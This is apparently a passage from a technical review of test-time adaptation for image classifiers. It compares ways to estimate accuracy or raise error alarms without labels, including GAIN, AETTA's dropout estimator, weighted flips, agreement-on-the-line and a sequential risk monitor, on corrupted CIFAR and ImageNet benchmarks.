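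Stream length also matters, but a length that is safe for one method may be far too long for another. On four held-out ImageNet-C corruption types, *RDumb* found that ETA's accuracy peaked after about 200 batches, then fell more slowly than it had risen. ETA's collapse showed only on the longer CCC streams. With ten classes, *RDumb* found no collapse with Tent even after 100 million CIFAR-10-C images, while in *AETTA* Tent's error reached 68 points within 150,000 images. The three runs behind that figure varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12 points, so chance also plays a part.

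### Adapting without changing the weights

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Correction Helps*, measured calibration as well as accuracy during continual adaptation. Their method, GAIN, leaves the network fixed and corrects only its output probabilities. For each class, it keeps a running estimate of where the features of that class lie. The distances between a new image's features and these class centres give a second set of probabilities, $q$. GAIN combines them with the network's own probabilities $s$:

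$$p_k\propto s_k^{\,1-\lambda}\,q_k^{\,\lambda}$$

GAIN chooses $\lambda$ separately for each image, where $\lambda=0$ keeps the network's answer and $\lambda=1$ replaces it. It calculates a third set of probabilities, which also allows for uncertainty about the class centres, and picks the $\lambda$ whose result has the best expected logarithmic score under that set.

Suppose the network gives "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, while the class centres give 0.2 and 0.8. If the third set of probabilities is 0.3 and 0.7, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.70 and the final probabilities are also 0.3 and 0.7. If the third set is 0.65 and 0.35, GAIN leaves the network's probabilities unchanged.

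On ImageNet-C, Zhang and colleagues report an accuracy of 61.9% with calibration close to that of the unadapted network. Adaptation therefore added little calibration error, whereas Tent collapsed on CIFAR-100-C. But the unadapted network may itself be poorly calibrated on corrupted images, so AC could still be far from the true accuracy. GAIN's predictions also depend on earlier images, because it uses its final predictions to update the class centres. A wrong prediction can move a centre and affect predictions on later images. Rejecting doubtful corrections reduces this feedback but doesn't eliminate it.

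## Prediction changes, resets and alarms

An adapting model can grow more confident while its accuracy collapses, so some methods judge accuracy by how stable the predictions are instead, either when part of the network is switched off or after the model has adapted to the new images. Another method only raises an alarm when the average error has become too high, without estimating accuracy.

### Disagreement with dropout copies

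The estimator in *AETTA* compares an adapting model with ten copies of itself altered by dropout, which sets randomly selected signals inside the network to zero. The current model and each copy classify every batch. The disagreement rate $D$ is the share of the copies' predictions that differ from the model's.

$D$ equals the error rate on average under two assumptions. The first is that the model and its copies behave like independent draws from one pool of models. The second is a form of calibration, in which a class predicted by a given share of the copies is the true class in that share of cases. Suppose that 70% of all possible copies label an image "cat" and 30% label it "dog". Two copies chosen at random then disagree with probability $2\times 0.7\times 0.3=0.42$. If 70% of such images show cats and 30% show dogs, as calibration implies, a random copy is wrong with the same probability.

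Collapse breaks the calibration assumption. If a network labels everything "frog" with near certainty, its copies do the same, so disagreement is close to zero even though most predictions are wrong. *AETTA* therefore multiplies $D$ by a penalty that grows as predictions crowd into fewer classes:

$$\text{estimated error}=\left(\frac{E}{\ln K}\right)^{-3}D$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes, and $E$ is the entropy of the softmax output averaged over the batch and all ten copies. If that average is spread evenly over the classes, $E$ equals $\ln K$ and the penalty is 1.

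Suppose a ten-class network labels half of a batch "frog" and half "truck" with near certainty, and the copies disagree with 2% of its predictions. Then $E$ is $\ln 2=0.693$ and $\ln K$ is 2.303, so the penalty is $(0.693/2.303)^{-3}$, or about 36.7, and the estimated error is 36.7 times 2%, or about 73%. If the batch contains equal numbers of all ten classes, at least 80% of the predictions must be wrong. The estimate is therefore too low, but much closer than the 2% from disagreement alone.

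The formula is unstable when collapse is severe. In the same example, 3% disagreement would give an estimated error of 110%, which a user would have to cap, while no disagreement would give 0%. The formula can also overestimate error on batches sorted by class. If a camera records 64 frogs in a row and the average output gives "frog" 99%, with the rest spread evenly, the penalty is about 26,000. A single disagreement among the 640 comparisons would then raise the estimated error to the cap, even if the network had classified every frog correctly.

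The exponent of 3 is a rule of thumb. *AETTA* reports that estimates on the CIFAR-100-C stream were often poor without the penalty, but changed little once the exponent was large enough. The theory behind the penalty also subtracts a correction term, which the estimator omits because its value is unknown. The term is never negative, so if the penalty is right, omitting the term makes the estimated error too high.

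The dropout rate also affects the estimate, since switching off more signals generally produces more disagreement. The experiments used rates of 0.4 for ten classes, 0.3 for 100 and 0.2 for 1,000. Without labels, a model's owner cannot check whether these rates suit a different network.

### How accurate the dropout estimate was

The table gives the estimator's mean absolute error (MAE) in percentage points when a ResNet-18 is reset before each corruption and when it adapts to all 15 in succession.

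| Adaptation method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 4.00 → 9.05 | 6.89 → 5.85 | 6.14 → 5.66 |
| EATA | 3.87 → 7.13 | 20.15 → 4.18 | 6.48 → 6.73 |
| SAR | 3.89 → 3.89 | 6.54 → 6.67 | 6.43 → 6.68 |
| CoTTA | 6.83 → 5.82 | 6.05 → 6.55 | 6.02 → 5.98 |
| RoTTA | 6.44 → 5.36 | 6.88 → 5.86 | 14.82 → 11.19 |
| SoTTA | 5.28 → 4.73 | 5.29 → 5.32 | 17.40 → 19.22 |

Many of these errors are close to the 4 or 5 points that chance alone can produce in batches of 64. With Tent on the CIFAR-100-C stream, the estimate was off by 5.85 points, while average confidence (AC) was off by 58. The estimator was more accurate than AC in 33 of the 36 tests, and less accurate by under half a point in the other three.

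EATA on CIFAR-100-C is unusual because the error was much larger with fresh starts than in succession. The network collapsed almost completely in succession, where its accuracy averaged at most 6%, but only partially with fresh starts. The penalty seems to handle partial collapse less well.

The estimator did worst on ImageNet-C with the larger ResNet-50. With fresh starts, its error was 28.28 points for RoTTA and 36.90 for SoTTA, both higher than AC's. The penalty may be part of the cause, because a batch of 64 images covers at most 64 of the 1,000 classes. A fully confident network therefore gets a penalty of at least 4.6 even if every prediction is right.

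*AETTA* also tested a simple alternative, measuring the adapted model's accuracy on 1,000 labelled clean images. On the CIFAR-100-C stream, this figure was within 1.7 points of the accuracy on corrupted images for EATA, whose network had collapsed, but 38 points off for SAR, whose network had not. Testing on clean images detects damage done by the updates, but it doesn't measure how difficult the corrupted images are.

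### Resetting on an estimate

Resetting a model undoes a collapse but also throws away useful adaptation, so the timing matters. *AETTA* tested a rule that resets the model when the five latest accuracy estimates are lower than the five before them, or when an estimate is below 20%.

The table compares this rule with three others on a stream of 15 corruption types, apparently CIFAR-100-C. It gives the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, relative to never resetting.

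| When the model resets | Tent | EATA | SAR | CoTTA | RoTTA | SoTTA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every batch | 33.58 | 51.28 | −7.00 | 1.65 | −22.57 | −26.40 | 5.09 |
| When average entropy falls below 0.2 | 24.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.97 | 0.00 | 3.69 |
| At each change of corruption | 38.93 | 22.17 | −3.25 | 1.51 | −7.63 | 0.68 | 8.74 |
| When the dropout estimate triggers it | 36.79 | 48.64 | −5.66 | 1.64 | −6.03 | −4.97 | 11.73 |

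The average gain of 11.73 points came almost entirely from Tent and EATA, the two methods that had collapsed. For the other four, the rule lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on average. The rule therefore helps mainly when the adaptation method is prone to collapse.

Resetting at each change of corruption gave a smaller average gain than resetting based on the estimate, even though it requires information that an owner wouldn't normally have. The whole difference comes from EATA, which was already failing during the first corruption, before any change could trigger a reset. Without EATA, the average gain would be 6.05 points for resets at each change and 4.35 for resets based on the estimate.

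The entropy rule reacted late with Tent, where it did not improve accuracy until the eighth corruption, and did not react at all with EATA, although that network had also collapsed.

Some unnecessary resets are unavoidable, because accuracy may fall due to harder images rather than bad updates. The decline trigger can also fire by chance. If it requires all five recent estimates to be below all five earlier ones, and the estimates are independent, this happens about once in 252 batches even when nothing has changed, which means roughly nine false resets over a CIFAR-100-C stream of about 2,350 batches. If the best achievable accuracy under a severe corruption is 15%, the 20% trigger would reset the model after every batch, even when the accuracy estimate is correct.

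### Weighted flips

Press and colleagues' weighted flips method estimates the original model's accuracy from how its predictions change during adaptation. They had found that entropy minimization sorts a network's features into tighter clusters. Adaptation should therefore change few predictions if the features are already well clustered, which usually goes with high accuracy, and many if they are poorly clustered.

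The method works as follows:

1. The original model classifies 1,000 of the new images.
2. The model adapts to the new images for 1,000 steps, with a method that then resets it to avoid collapse.
3. The adapted model classifies the same 1,000 images again.
4. Each image whose predicted class has changed adds its confidence percentile to a total $x$. The percentile is the image's original rank by confidence, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest.
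5. A fitted curve converts $x$ into an accuracy.

For a ResNet-50, the curve was

$$\text{estimated accuracy (in \%)}=0.00036x^2-0.32x+75.66$$

Suppose 300 predictions change and their average percentile is 0.4. Then $x$ is 120 and the estimated accuracy is about 42%. If the average percentile were 0.2 instead, $x$ would be 60 and the estimate about 58%.

Fitting the curve requires labelled images at several levels of accuracy. Press and colleagues used the clean ImageNet validation images and the ImageNet-C corruption types reserved for tuning. The curve limits the estimates to between about 4.5% and 75.7%. The lower limit explains the error of 4.58 points on the deliberately obfuscated images, where the true accuracy was close to zero.

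Weighted flips had a lower mean absolute error than confidence optimal transport (COT) over 23 ImageNet-style datasets, averaging 5.75 points. But COT was more accurate on all four synthetic-corruption benchmarks, including ImageNet-C, where weighted flips had an error of 4.79 points, about twice COT's. The confidence weights reduced the average error only slightly, since a plain count of changed predictions with a straight-line fit had an average error of 6.14 points.

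Weighted flips needs far fewer images than COT. With 1,000 images for adaptation, 100 of which were also used to count prediction changes, its error on ImageNet-C was 6.52 points, far below COT's error with 1,000 images.

The curve also transfers only partly to other networks. On ImageNet-C, the ResNet-50 curve gave an error of 8.34 points for a vision transformer, and refitting it on that transformer lowered the error to 1.64. The method worked poorly on CIFAR-10, where adaptation changed at most about five predictions per corrupted set. Its error on clean CIFAR-10 images was 16.64 points even with a refitted curve.

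The full procedure takes 1,000 steps, so with batches of 64 it processes 64,000 images, more than an ImageNet-C test set contains. In a stream of growing corruption, these images arrive over time, so the corruption may change before the estimate is ready unless the owner stores a small sample and reuses it.

### Agreement between adapted models

The share of images on which two models predict the same class can also serve as an accuracy estimate. On the CIFAR-100-C stream, *AETTA* compared models from different training runs and found that this estimate had an average error of 8.17 points, against 5.74 for the dropout estimate. Comparing a model with its own version from one update earlier gave an average error of 54 points, because the two nearly always agree.

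Kim, Sun and colleagues, in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, use agreement in a less direct way. Earlier researchers had plotted many models' accuracy on new images against their accuracy on clean ones. After a rescaling with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, the points often lie close to a line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{test}})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{clean}})+b$$

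The agreement rates of pairs of models often follow nearly the same line. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so an owner can find $a$ and $b$ from agreement rates and use them to convert each model's clean accuracy into an estimate of its accuracy on the new images. For example, if $a$ is 0.7 and $b$ is −0.2, a model with 95% clean accuracy should be about 83% accurate on the new images.

For some corruptions, results on clean and corrupted images do not fall close to a line. On CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise, the linear relation between clean and noisy results had an $R^2$ of only 0.39 for accuracy and 0.18 for agreement. After adaptation with Tent, both values rounded to 1.00, and the error of the accuracy estimates fell from 11.99 points to 2.34. The smaller error is for the adapted models, so the method does not solve the problem for an owner who wants to keep a fixed model.

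A theorem from earlier work suggests why adaptation helps. If a shift only rescales the class means and the spread around them, without changing their directions, the accuracies of all linear classifiers lie exactly on a line. The two-class example satisfies this condition. Tripling the noise divides $\Phi^{-1}$ of the accuracy by three, so a classifier with 84.1% clean accuracy falls to 63.1%, and one with 69.1% falls to 56.6%. Kim and colleagues found that adaptation brings real networks close to this condition. Before adaptation, Gaussian noise considerably changed the directions of the feature means and spreads. Afterwards, the directions almost matched those for clean images.

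The theorem covers accuracy, but the estimates also depend on agreement following the same line, which Kim and colleagues observed but did not prove. If every model in the pool classified noisy trucks as frogs, agreement would stay high while accuracy fell, and the estimates would be too high.

Models adapted with different learning rates, batch sizes or numbers of steps fell on roughly the same line, so an owner can also use it to choose the settings with the best estimated accuracy. On CIFAR-10-C, the settings chosen this way came within 1 point of the best available accuracy.

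### An alarm instead of an estimate

Some decisions, such as whether to take a model out of service, only require knowing whether the error has passed a limit. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) developed an alarm for such decisions. It tests whether the average error since the start of the stream exceeds the original model's error on clean data by more than a chosen tolerance.

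With labels, the test would compare two bounds. $U$ is an upper bound on the clean error, and $L_t$ is a lower bound on the average error over the first $t$ batches. The alarm goes off when

$$L_t>U+\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. An ordinary confidence interval would not be suitable for $L_t$, because an owner who checks it after every batch gets many chances of a false alarm. The method uses a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that hold at all times together with a stated probability.

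Without labels, the monitor flags every image whose softmax confidence is below a threshold. Some flagged predictions are right and some unflagged ones are wrong, so the true error rate is

$$P(\text{wrong})=P(\text{flagged})-P(\text{flagged, right})+P(\text{unflagged, wrong})$$

Only the flagged share is known. The monitor subtracts the share of clean images that are flagged but right, and treats the result as a lower bound on the error. This is valid if, on average over the stream,

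$$P(\text{flagged, right})\le P_{\text{clean}}(\text{flagged, right})+P(\text{unflagged, wrong})$$

Suppose 8% of clean images are flagged but classified correctly, and the monitor flags 45% of the images in the stream. The lower bound on the error is then 45% − 8% = 37%. If 10% of the stream's images are flagged but classified correctly and 12% are unflagged but misclassified, the true error is 47% and the bound holds. If those shares are 25% and 5%, the condition fails. The true error is only 25%, and the monitor may raise a false alarm.

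The monitor needs confidence to separate right predictions from wrong ones, but the confidences don't have to be calibrated. Overconfidence leaves more wrong predictions unflagged, which makes the condition easier to satisfy but can delay or prevent the alarm. When noise triples in the two-class example, the error rises from 16% to 37%, but any fixed threshold flags fewer images, so the monitor would not raise an alarm. This happens even though confidence still ranks right predictions above wrong ones more often than not. A good ranking is therefore not enough, because the threshold also has to keep working on corrupted images.

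Schirmer and colleagues choose the threshold on 1,000 labelled clean images, balancing missed errors against needless flags. If the model adapts, they choose the threshold again after every update, because methods such as Tent lower the model's uncertainty over time.

### Noise rising to severity 5

In the experiment closest to a stream of growing corruption, Schirmer and colleagues gave a vision transformer ImageNet images with Gaussian noise that rose gradually from none to severity 5. They tested the model both fixed and adapted with Tent. For each version, they monitored the error rate and the Brier score, which is based on the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the true label.

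The average error eventually passed the limit both with and without Tent, though Tent delayed it. A monitor with access to the labels raised the alarm first, and the monitor using the unlabelled bound raised it soon after. The researchers also tried using one minus the softmax confidence in place of each image's error, which amounts to using AC. This missed the violation in three of the four cases, although it used the same confidences as the unlabelled monitor.

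The monitor also worked on other streams. When the noise was at severity 5 from the start, it raised the alarm within 25 batches for every adaptation method shown. It raised no alarm on clean ImageNet images or on satellite photographs where the error rose but stayed within the limit. On yearbook portraits, it detected the violation for every adaptation method, while direct substitution missed it each time.

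To test the monitor on a collapsing model, Schirmer and colleagues ran Tent with a learning rate of 0.1 on mild noise. The model soon assigned every image to a single class, and the alarm went off shortly afterwards. The alarm probably worked because of the labelled clean images. A collapsed model gets nearly all of them wrong too, so the new threshold flags almost everything.

### The guarantee and its limits

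With the settings in these experiments, the probability of a false alarm at any time in the stream is at most 20%. This guarantee holds only if the images are independent and the condition on flagged predictions is met. It does not cover how quickly the monitor detects a real problem.

Averaging from the start of the stream can delay an alarm for a long time. Suppose the error is 20% for 1,000 batches and then jumps to 50%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the running average stays within the limit for another 200 batches, so even a monitor that had every label would not raise an alarm until then. Uncertainty in the clean error adds to the delay by raising the limit. By Schirmer and colleagues' formula, 1,000 clean images add about 6 points to the limit and 100 images would add about 19. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that using only 100 made little difference.

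The condition on flagged predictions held throughout the rising-noise experiment. It failed for the whole stream in one case, the fixed transformer on images with severity 5 noise from the start. Schirmer and colleagues attribute this to the threshold, which doesn't change if the model doesn't. Too many correct predictions fell below it, so the bound could exceed the true error. The true error was over the limit, so an alarm would have been correct, but the guarantee against false alarms no longer applied. They leave a better way of setting thresholds for fixed models to future work.

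The condition held in nearly every test of adapting models, apart from slight violations early in some streams. However, softmax confidence worked poorly with methods that adapt only the network's last layer, and the alarm failed under severe shifts. Replacing confidence with the distance to the nearest class centre gave a tighter bound.

### What each method requires

| Method | What it provides | Labels | Models | Extra computation |
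|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout estimate (*AETTA*) | Accuracy of the current model | None | One | Ten more classifications of each batch |
| Weighted flips (Press and colleagues) | Accuracy of the original model | Clean and corrupted images, to fit the curve | One | Up to 1,000 adaptation steps per estimate |
| Agreement after adaptation (Kim and colleagues) | Accuracy of each adapted model | Clean images | Several | Adapting and running every model |
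| Sequential monitor (Schirmer and colleagues) | Alarm when average error passes a limit | Clean images | One | Reclassifying the clean images after each update |

The dropout estimate is the only one of the four that works without any labelled images, and it takes fairly little computation. The monitor takes more, since with 1,000 clean images and batches of 32, it classifies about 31 clean images for every new one. Schirmer and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold less often to reduce this. Weighted flips adds little computation if the owner is already adapting the model, but someone with a fixed model would have to run the adaptation just to get the estimate.

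None of the four methods requires labels from the stream, but an owner needs them to check whether a method's assumptions, such as the monitor's condition, hold there. Even a small random sample of labelled images would also measure accuracy directly, however overconfident the model is. These labels go out of date as the corruption or the model changes, so the owner has to collect new ones from time to time, as IUPM does.
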